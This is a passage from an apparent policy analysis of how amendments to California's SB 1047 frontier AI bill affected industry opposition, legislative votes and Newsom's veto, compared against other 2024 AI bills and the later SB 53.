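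Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, at a time when California had a large budget deficit. Dropping the proposed state office made sense for that purpose, but it was less likely to satisfy Meta, whose main stated concern was open-source innovation.

This explanation accounts well for Wald's opposition and for much of what Lofgren and Eshoo wrote. It probably applies to Meta too, although McKinley's doubt that anyone could fix the bill suggests that Meta wanted more than one exemption. It does not account for OpenAI's opposition, because Kwon mentioned open models only in passing, as an example of a trade-off that the federal government should handle. His argument would have applied even if Wiener had exempted open models completely.

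The California Chamber's opposition fits both explanations. Wiener had not addressed one of its coalition's longest-running objections, responsibility for misuse, which the coalition had raised since at least June. But the Chamber also rejected state regulation of frontier models, and never said it would become neutral if he resolved the misuse objection. Resolving it would probably have deprived the Chamber of a good argument without changing its position.

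The two explanations are therefore closer than they appear. Wiener could have offered more to open developers, and some might have softened their opposition. But protection against misuse was one of the bill's main purposes, so the concession most likely to win over Meta or Wald would have removed much of what the sponsors wanted to achieve. It also would not have addressed OpenAI and the Chamber's federal objection.

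### Tone and campaign effort

Some individual critics came to view the bill more favorably but still opposed it. On 7 August, Lofgren praised little beyond the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, and asked the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Twelve days later, she and Eshoo acknowledged substantial improvements in a second letter but made a firmer request, that the Legislature not pass the bill in its current form. By then Lofgren had also asked Newsom for a veto.

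The California Chamber's language grew harsher. In June its coalition credited Wiener with "important steps" on open-source concerns, but by 23 August it was declaring in capital letters that it strongly opposed the bill. Some of the difference comes from the kind of document, because a notice sent to legislators just before a vote has to be blunter than a letter to committee staff. Even so, the response was no milder after the larger concessions of August than after the smaller ones of June.

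Kwon's letter for OpenAI was polite throughout. He thanked Wiener for his leadership and described the debate as thoughtful. The exchanges in July had been harsher. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, had mocked the bill's supporters for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement partly focused on the danger that AI could destroy humanity, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz said that Wiener had accused it of fearmongering. Kwon's letter was still an escalation, because OpenAI had not registered any opposition in July. He sent copies to Newsom, to the leader of the state Senate and to the members of the Assembly.

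The most prominent opponents did not visibly reduce their efforts. Between 19 and 23 August, Lofgren and Eshoo, OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the California Chamber's coalition all made new appeals against the bill. The approaching Assembly vote explains much of this activity, and they might have campaigned even harder against the July text. If any opponents quietly stopped lobbying after the amendments, they were most likely organisations that had opposed the bill only conditionally, such as Google and BSA. That would have helped Wiener without appearing in the public letters.

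## What the votes and the veto message show

Even if few companies changed their positions, the amendments could have won over the politicians who decided the bill's fate. The roll calls suggest that the softened bill had few votes to spare in the Assembly. The concessions did much less to address the reasons Newsom gave for his veto, and one of them strengthened his main objection.

### The totals

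The California Legislature's history of the bill records nine votes.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
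| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

The California Chamber of Commerce's annual vote record (CalChamber, 2024) gives the same floor totals. The Los Angeles Times reported a different Assembly vote, 41–9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 members voting aye and 16 voting no.

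The transcript on CalMatters Digital Democracy shows that the presiding officer announced the same figure as the newspaper's when the roll closed. Members evidently added votes afterwards, as they did on uncontested bills that afternoon. A firearms bill, for example, had 58 ayes when the roll closed and 76 in the Journal. Wiener's figure was probably an early or mistaken count.

### A narrow majority in the Assembly

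The bill had exactly 41 ayes when the roll closed, the minimum needed to pass the 80-seat Assembly. The presiding officer had called for votes eight times, compared with about three for most other bills that afternoon. Assemblymember Steve Bennett, who presented the bill for Wiener, had just told the chamber he believed it was "a close bill".

According to the party labels in the CalChamber record, 46 Democrats and two Republicans voted aye, while nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no. Fifteen members did not vote, two of them because they were ill. A bill needs a fixed number of ayes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. The Chamber therefore counts abstentions in its favour, and notes that some legislators abstain to avoid voting against a colleague. Seven Democrats who had answered the morning roll call abstained on SB 1047, a Democratic senator's bill. They and the seven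 who voted no made up almost a quarter of the Democrats present that day.

The bill received 48 votes, seven more than it needed. If eight of those supporters would have rejected the July text, with its new state office and perjury provision, then the August amendments saved the bill. That is plausible but unproven. The seven late ayes may have come from reluctant members who waited until the bill had enough votes to pass, or from members who were away from their desks.

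The floor debate somewhat supports the idea that a milder bill was easier to pass. Five members spoke in favour of the bill and nobody spoke against it. Bennett called it the "lightest touch" imaginable, Rick Chavez Zbur also called it light-touch, and Jim Wood called it modest. Devon Mathis, one of the two Republican supporters, said it was time for large technology companies to follow some rules: "Not a lot, but something." These arguments would have been harder to make for the July text.

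Bennett made the bill sound milder than it was. He told members that companies would be held accountable only after a catastrophe, although the state could have sought fines for much smaller harms and injunctions for any breach. He also said that the bill did not concern how other people used a developer's model, but the duty of care covered misuse.

Supporters also gave reasons that had little to do with concessions. Al Muratsuchi said he had worried that the bill would drive AI developers out of California, and had raised this with one of its sponsors. He supported it because Congress had failed to act. Wood and Zbur also argued that California could not wait for Congress.

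A June committee vote allows a limited comparison between support for the earlier text and for the softer August version, and no committee member moved towards the bill. Eight members of the Assembly privacy committee voted for it on 18 June, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). In August, six of them voted for it again, one was ill, and the eighth, Jacqui Irwin, voted no. The committee's three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, abstained in June and voted no in August.

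### Why more senators voted no in August

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May, when it still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision, to nine in August, after Wiener had removed both.

The contrast between the May and August Senate votes is much smaller once senators who did not vote are counted. In May, one senator voted no and seven did not vote, so eight of the 40 withheld their support. In August, nine voted no and one did not vote, for a total of ten, so the bill lost two ayes overall.

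CalChamber's list of senators' votes in May shows that Shannon Grove, a Republican, cast the only no. Two other Republicans, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, voted aye. Six senators listed as Republicans in the October record did not vote: Marie Alvarado-Gil, Brian Dahle, Brian Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello and Kelly Seyarto. Ben Allen, a Democrat, was absent.

That record lists nine Republican senators, matching the number of noes in August, so the Republicans most likely all voted no. If so, the six who had not voted in May voted no in August, and Ochoa Bogh and Wilk switched from aye to no. It would also mean that 30 Democrats voted for the bill each time, so the amendments produced no net change in Democratic votes. The matching numbers do not prove that the Republicans voted together, but at least one senator must have switched from aye to no, because only eight had not voted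 aye in May.

Republicans had often abstained in the spring. Niello and Wilk did not vote in the Judiciary Committee in April, and Jones and Seyarto did not vote in Appropriations in May, according to Open States' roll calls.

Wilk explained his early votes at the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). He had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because he did not understand much of the subject, but after reading more about AI he decided to vote aye because he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation". He did not mention any concession. At the same hearing, the committee's Democratic chair, Bill Dodd, said he appreciated the amendments Wiener had accepted and recommended an aye vote. Dodd's remark is direct evidence that amendments helped with a legislator, but it concerns the modest changes made in April.

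The louder opposition campaign best explains the additional noes. In May, a senator could abstain with little attention from either side, but that became harder once more than a hundred organisations had registered opposition. Wood told the Assembly that some of his colleagues had been lobbied to wait for the federal government. The noes also began before the largest concessions, with one in the Assembly Judiciary Committee in July.

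The letters from Democratic members of Congress explain less of the change in the Senate, because they were most likely to influence other Democrats, whose support there probably held steady. They may have mattered more in the Assembly, where seven Democrats voted no and the argument for leaving AI to the federal government was clearly circulating. Wiener took the letters seriously enough to answer Lofgren point by point in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), but no dissenting Democrat's vote can be traced to the letters.

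The Assembly had also made the bill stricter in June by requiring outside audits and removing the exemption for models judged safe. Senators had not voted on those changes in May, and their August vote was formally on whether to accept the Assembly's amendments. A senator who liked the May version could therefore have objected to the new burdens. But this explanation does not work for Irwin, who voted for the June changes in committee. The Chamber's August notice to legislators also focused on other complaints, such as the know-your-customer rule and responsibility for misuse.

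### The price of leaving the suspense file

The Assembly Appropriations Committee could have ended the bill on 15 August by holding it on the suspense file. Gillmore (2024) reports in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* that committee staff had estimated the bill would cost up to $10 million a year. The cost could have been higher if the state needed more staff to oversee the rules, and the courts would have had extra expenses if the bill led to lawsuits.

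Abolishing the Frontier Model Division was an obvious way to reduce that cost during a budget deficit, and Wiener had said the August changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances. Removing the Division was therefore probably one of the concessions needed to get the bill out of committee.

The fiscal case has weaknesses, though. The July text let the Division charge fees to cover its costs, so developers might eventually have paid for it. The August text also moved much of the Division's work to other state offices and enlarged the Board of Frontier Models.

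Cost to the state explains the other concessions less well. Dropping the perjury provision and limiting fines might have saved some court time, but the change to a reasonable care standard and the $10 million floor for fine-tuned models would have saved the state little money. Wiener more likely made those two changes to satisfy Anthropic and other critics, or to improve the bill's chances in the coming Assembly vote.

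Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, voted for the bill in June, when it still included the Division, and again on the Assembly floor. These votes make it unlikely that she wanted to kill the bill, but she could still have insisted on a cheaper or less controversial version.

AB 2930, an AI bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, shows what an appropriations committee could demand. It would have restricted discriminatory AI in areas including housing, finance, insurance and health care. The Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that both AB 2930 and SB 1047 had come out of appropriations weaker. AB 2930 had passed the Assembly 50–14 in May, but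 that majority had not protected it. Wiener had good reason to think that refusing amendments could lead to his bill's defeat.

The committee gave no reasons for its decision, so it is possible that it would have released SB 1047 with only the Division removed, or even unchanged.

### Newsom's reasons and the concessions

Newsom gave several reasons for rejecting the bill in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The table compares them with the amendments.

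| Newsom's objection | Whether the amendments addressed it | Whether an amendment could have |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous | No; the cost thresholds made the bill narrower | Yes, by covering cheaper models |
| It ignored whether an AI system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data | No | Only by rebuilding the bill around uses of AI |
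| It applied stringent standards even to the basic functions of a large system | Partly, through lighter enforcement and the reasonable care standard | Partly, by limiting the duties to dangerous uses |
| It lacked a basis in empirical analysis of AI's capabilities, and regulation had to keep pace with the technology | Partly, through yearly updates to the computing thresholds | Partly, by adding a test of capability |

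Newsom's main objection was that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times reported. The Hill quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models" might be equally or more dangerous.

Wiener's concessions had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection. In June he had replaced the April performance test with the $100 million cost threshold. Suppose a better training method later let a company spend $20 million to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The April text would have covered the new model, but the final text would not. The yearly updates to the computing thresholds could not have closed this gap, because they did not apply to the $100 million threshold.

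Restoring the April test would not have fully met Newsom's objection either, because a small model built for one dangerous task might not match the largest models' general performance. To meet it, Wiener would have had to cover far more developers, and such a bill would have been hard to pass. Bennett had answered the charge that the bill would stifle innovation by saying it did not apply to small startups. The bill had exactly 41 Assembly votes when the roll closed, so covering startups might have lost the bill its majority.

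The objection about high-risk settings resembled one that opponents had made all year. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith", but said these could not fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Wiener could not have met this objection without writing a different bill. Rules for AI used in hiring or medicine would also have done little to stop a general-purpose model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

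Of Newsom's complaints, the concessions should have best answered the one about stringent standards. Michigan Public (2024) reported his concern that the requirements could burden California's leading AI companies. The August amendments had already limited fines and removed the criminal penalties, but he still considered the standards too strict. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (thezvi) replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This fairly describes much of the bill, but it leaves out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

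Newsom accepted only part of the opponents' case. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks and accepting that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not.

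Newsom also called for proactive safeguards and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. The July text came closer to this than the final one because it allowed fines before anyone was harmed, so Wiener had given up something Newsom said he wanted.

### What the message cannot show about motive

Newsom did not criticise the perjury provision, the Frontier Model Division or fines for harmless violations, all of which Wiener had already removed. A governor has no reason to object to provisions that are no longer in a bill, so we can't tell from his silence whether the amendments settled concerns he had about them or he had never cared.

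Newsom's stated reasons also leave it unclear what kind of bill he would have signed. He complained that SB 1047 covered too few models and that it was too strict with the ones it covered. A broader but lighter law could in principle have met both complaints. But it would have covered many of the smaller companies that had opposed SB 1047, and he did not say whether he would have supported it over their objections.

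Economic interests played some part, because Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The message does not show how much weight he gave to those companies' lobbying, to pressure from fellow Democrats or to his own political plans. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Her praise fits poorly with his complaint that the bill did not cover smaller models, but it shows only how she saw the veto.

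The votes gave Newsom little reason to fear an override. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. In the final votes, 30 senators supported the bill, three more than an override requires, but only 48 Assembly members did, six too few.

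## How amendments changed industry positions on other AI bills

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 from April 2024 until the veto, despite Wiener's amendments. In August 2024, however, it dropped its opposition to two other AI bills after their authors amended them, so it was willing to bargain over AI regulation.

### How often the Chamber became neutral

At the end of the 2024 session, CalChamber (2024) published the final status of the Chamber's priority bills and its position on each. The table counts these bills by the position printed in each entry, leaving out those the Chamber supported. It includes bills on which the Chamber was neutral only if the entry attributes that position to amendments, which excludes AB 98, a warehouse bill that the Chamber called a "reasonable compromise".

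| Chamber's final position | Bills | Signed | Vetoed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral after amendments | 17 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Oppose unless amended | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Oppose | 105 | 19 | 17 | 69 |

The Chamber became neutral on 17 of these 132 bills, or about one in eight, so its continued opposition to SB 1047 was typical. It became neutral on a quarter of the 56 bills that reached Newsom. Those bills are probably the fairer comparison, because many of the others died in their first committee, before their authors had much reason to bargain.

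The Chamber chose which bills to list and described the amendments in its own words. If it settled a minor dispute over a bill early, that bill may never have become a priority, and the list would understate how often amendments change its position. The list also doesn't show how many of the 115 opposed bills had been amended.

Bills were much more likely to become law when the Chamber was neutral. Newsom signed all 14 of the neutral bills that reached him but vetoed 19 of the 42 that the Chamber still opposed. Some of that difference must come from the bills themselves, since an amendment that satisfies the Chamber may also remove what the governor would have objected to.

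The list shows that the Chamber became neutral on a job-training bill because of amendments made on 19 August, the day Wiener's main concessions entered SB 1047. It did the same on a textile-recycling bill amended on 22 August, the day of SB 1047's final changes. These dates weaken the excuse that the August amendments to SB 1047 came too late for a large organisation like the Chamber to reconsider its position.

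Hostility to Wiener doesn't explain the Chamber's position either. The Chamber supported his bills on car break-ins and housing fees, and amendments in April moved it from opposed to neutral on his SB 988, which concerned freelance workers' contracts. It had complained that SB 988 created liability "even where no harm occurred", much as critics of SB 1047 complained about fines for harmless violations.

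### AB 2013: training data

AB 2013 required AI developers to describe the data they used to train their systems. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, one of the Democrats who voted against SB 1047, wrote the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the June version would have applied to any AI system available to Californians and required developers to publish a summary of their datasets covering twelve points, including who owned the data, whether any of it was copyrighted and whether it contained personal information.

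Eleven associations opposed that version. Five represented insurers, banks or title companies, which had reason to worry about the bill's broad definition of AI. A coalition including TechNet said the definition arguably captured "regression-based models", ordinary statistical tools that businesses have used for decades. The coalition wanted the bill limited to high-risk AI.

Irwin narrowed the bill differently. According to LexBlog, the amendments of 19 August appear to have limited it to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. The Chamber said it dropped its opposition because the bill now covered only generative systems that the public could use and that were developed since the start of 2022. It also credited a change to "high-level summaries", but the June text already used that phrase, so the narrower scope is the more likely reason.

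The Chamber is a general business lobby, and this concession benefited most of its members. A bank that predicted loan defaults with a statistical model, for example, no longer had to publish anything about its data, though the companies behind the best-known chatbots still did.

Wiener could not offer an equivalent concession, because SB 1047 had applied to only a handful of developers from the start. Most Chamber members worried only about the bill's indirect effects, that models would become scarcer, more expensive or less open, and raising the coverage threshold did little to address that.

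The votes on AB 2013 also shifted more than those on SB 1047. The Assembly passed the broad version 52–8 in May, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024). After amendments narrowed the bill, the Senate approved it 38–0 and the Assembly 75–0, according to *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom's desk* by the Transparency Coalition, which had campaigned for the bill. AB 2013 was a much easier vote than any version of SB 1047 because it required companies to disclose information but did not stop them from releasing anything.

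### SB 942: labels for AI-generated content

SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, shows the change of position most clearly because the Chamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the technology trade group NetChoice all wrote about it both before and after the amendments.

In June the groups opposed the bill in TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024). The bill would have required developers to offer the public a tool for detecting AI-generated content, and to put visible and hidden marks in everything their systems produced. The groups argued first that such standards should be federal, and also that the technology wasn't ready. They wrote that marking text was still nearly impossible, and that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and inserted fake marks.

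On 24 August the four groups sent Becker a second letter, *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), saying they were "proud to remove" their opposition. They still expected the bill to require significant investment, but the amendments and a later start date had eased their worries about feasibility and about damage to the AI systems themselves.

Becker had kept the detection tool and the hidden marks. CalChamber lists what he changed:

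- A company could restrict access to the detection tool if there was a demonstrable risk to the system's security.
- It had to add hidden marks only where this was technically feasible and reasonable.
- It had 96 hours instead of 72 to withdraw a licence from a customer it knew had improperly modified the system.
- The law would take effect later.

The groups dropped their opposition to SB 942 even though the amendments did not make it a federal standard. They were therefore willing to set aside their preference for federal law once the practical burdens became tolerable. The Chamber's objection that SB 1047 addressed a federal matter may also have been less absolute than it sounded, although catastrophic weapons are more clearly a national issue than labels on images.

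The licence rule in SB 942 made a company partly responsible for what a customer did, but the company had to act only once it knew about the violation, and it had a fixed deadline. SB 1047 would have required developers to anticipate misuse by strangers and take reasonable care to prevent it. Wiener could have copied the SB 942 approach, but that would have defeated much of his purpose, because a developer might learn of the misuse only after a mass-casualty attack.

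Becker also gave companies longer to prepare, while Wiener's August amendments to SB 1047 brought annual audits forward by two years.

Industry does not seem to have resumed its opposition to SB 942. In 2026 legislators considered a bill to update the law before its labelling duties began that August. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded no opposition to the bill, and TechNet's position was "support if amended".

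### AB 2499: losing the "job killer" label

A concession can also soften the Chamber's opposition without ending it. The Chamber calls the bills it considers most damaging "job killers". In 2024 it removed that label from AB 2499, Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo's bill on leave for workers affected by crime.

The original bill would have extended up to 12 weeks of leave to workers at companies with as few as five employees. Amendments in May and June raised the minimum to 25 employees and limited both the reasons for taking leave and, in some cases, its length. CalChamber announced in *Job Killer Bills Miss Key Legislative Deadline* (2024) that it would remove the "job killer" label because of changes agreed with Schiavo. It still opposed the bill because larger employers faced a new obligation, but Newsom signed it.

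Losing the "job killer" label may have improved a bill's chances considerably. None of the twelve bills that still carried the label in the Chamber's final 2024 report had passed the Legislature. This comparison overstates the label's effect, though, because a bill that dies in February has no chance to lose it. AB 2374, another bill that lost the label, still died on the suspense file.

SB 1047 could not make this kind of progress because the Chamber never marked it as a current or former "job killer" in its list of privacy and cybersecurity bills. The list was in order of priority, and SB 1047 was at the top. The Chamber also gave Wiener no credit for his amendments in its final entry on the bill. It said that developers had to "guarantee that no critical harm will ever arise", when the final text required only reasonable care. The Chamber did sometimes explain authors' concessions in bills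 it still opposed, as in its entries on AB 2499 and AB 2374.

### AB 3211: AI companies break with the Chamber

AB 3211 divided the industry. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the Appropriations chair, wrote it to help people tell real content from synthetic content. The bill would have required AI companies to attach provenance data, which records where a piece of content came from. It would also have required large online platforms to label what users posted, and makers of cameras and other recording devices to let owners add provenance data to their recordings.

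Wicks loosened the requirements for developers and platforms on 22 August and lowered the penalties a day later. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) lists OpenAI and the software company Adobe as supporters of the bill as of 25 August, and the Chamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and NetChoice as opponents. Microsoft also wrote in support, according to Jackson's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (2024).

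Amendments probably helped to win some of this support. In April, the software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, objected to the range of content covered, the verification tools and an "unworkable" system for reporting failures. Legislators later dropped the notices about failed watermarks, as Kobie reports in *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*. The August list of opponents does not include BSA.

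But the companies gave other reasons. Jason Kwon, who signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 that same month, wrote that provenance standards would help people understand where content came from, especially in an election year. Adobe said it had always shared the bill's goal and had given technical advice on it. Neither statement shows that the company had opposed the earlier text.

Both companies also had less to lose than other businesses. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 already used a provenance standard from an industry group that included Microsoft and Adobe. AB 3211 would have placed much of the extra work on social media platforms and camera makers. The Chamber complained that the bill could entrench market leaders, because one company seemed closer than its rivals to a working method for marking text.

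Two days after becoming neutral on SB 942, the same four trade groups explained why they still opposed AB 3211 in TechNet's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), dated 26 August. They thanked Wicks for significant progress but said that platforms could not reliably label everything users posted, particularly video and audio. They also objected to putting provenance features in every new recording device, and to giving the state full reports of security tests, because those reports might help attackers.

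The letter repeated, almost word for word, the argument for federal standards that the groups had made against SB 942 in June. The specific burdens on platforms and device makers better explain why the groups accepted one bill and rejected the other, since they had made the same argument against both.

The groups also proposed to Wicks that a manufacturer could sell at least one device with provenance features instead of adding them to all its products, and that companies could redact sensitive details from their test reports. They looked forward to further talks the next year. The Chamber therefore regarded AB 3211 as a bill it might eventually accept, whereas three days earlier it had said SB 1047 could not be fixed.

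AB 3211 did not pass, despite support from three major technology companies. The Assembly had approved an earlier version 62–0, but the bill ended the session on the Senate's inactive file without a final vote there.

### Which concessions moved the Chamber

The table sets the two bills on which the Chamber became neutral beside three that it went on opposing.

| Bill | Main concessions | Chamber's final position |
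|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Most kinds of AI left out; nothing developed before 2022 covered | Neutral |
| SB 942 | Hidden marks only where feasible; more time to comply | Neutral |
| AB 2499 | Smallest employers left out; narrower leave | Opposed, without the "job killer" label |
| AB 3211 | Looser labelling duties; lower penalties | Opposed |
| SB 1047 | No new regulator or perjury provision; fewer fines; reasonable care | Opposed |

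Irwin and Becker changed who their bills covered or what companies had to do. Wiener's largest August concessions changed how SB 1047 would be enforced but left its main safety duties in place.

The Chamber seems to care about enforcement as well as duties. AB 2552 banned two rodenticides and originally gave private citizens a new right to sue. The Chamber became neutral once the author removed the right to sue, even though the ban remained. In AB 2374, the author removed a rule that would have made businesses jointly liable for their cleaning contractors' violations. The Chamber stayed opposed, now because of a remaining duty to notify a union.

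The Chamber's position seems to have depended on whether the author removed what it disliked most. In the final report, the Chamber's strongest complaint about SB 1047 was that developers could be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. The August concessions reduced that liability but did not remove it.

This explanation rests on only a few bills, and much of the evidence comes from the Chamber's own summaries. AB 2013 and SB 942 were also milder than SB 1047 even before they were amended. The Chamber might have fought any bill that could block a model's release, even if it imposed no liability for misuse.

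### SB 53: a second attempt

Wiener's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, was closer to a test of what a different design could achieve. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED (2025). The bill would require the biggest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. This emphasis on disclosure was close to what Anthropic had called the "safety core" of SB 1047.

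SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 and Wiener had refused. But it also protected whistleblowers at AI companies of any size who reported dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had asked for narrower protections in 2024, but it evidently did not require them to support SB 53.

Dario Amodei told KQED that SB 1047 had contained a good idea, but that complying with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid and the tests would soon have become outdated. His criticism fits the July 2024 text better than the final one, in which Wiener had relaxed the demand for detailed test plans. Amodei also remembered having "mixed feelings", which matches his letter of August 2024. A later bill built around transparency won an endorsement that SB 1047, which was built around safety duties, had not won even after heavy amendment.

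KQED reported that large business and technology trade associations still opposed SB 53, although Wiener had narrowed it the week before to cover only large AI programs. Some may not have had time to respond to the change. Still, their opposition suggests that they objected to more than the features Wiener removed from SB 1047. Like SB 1047 but unlike AB 2013, SB 53 was aimed mainly at a few large developers, so narrowing it did little for most members of a general business lobby.

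The politics had changed as well. After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group on AI regulation, and Wiener said he had written SB 53 to match its findings. A company that fought the bill would therefore have been disputing the findings of the governor's advisers. Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws that summer, which might have encouraged some companies to hold out for a federal rule and others to accept a mild state law as a model for one. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

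Anthropic's commercial position helps explain its endorsement of SB 53. Amodei said the company already did what the bill required while growing quickly and making a profit, and that other large companies could do the same. OpenAI's support for AB 3211 had a similar basis, since it already attached provenance data to some of its images. OpenAI likewise backed a bill on chatbot safety for children in an August 2026 letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), which described the bill as building on measures already in OpenAI's products.

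However, requirements that matched existing practice did not win OpenAI's support for SB 1047. Jackson reported that two former employees complained to Newsom in 2024 that the company was opposing requirements it mostly claimed to follow voluntarily. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. OpenAI's support for state laws on provenance and children's safety is consistent with Kwon's 2024 distinction between narrower problems and catastrophic risks.
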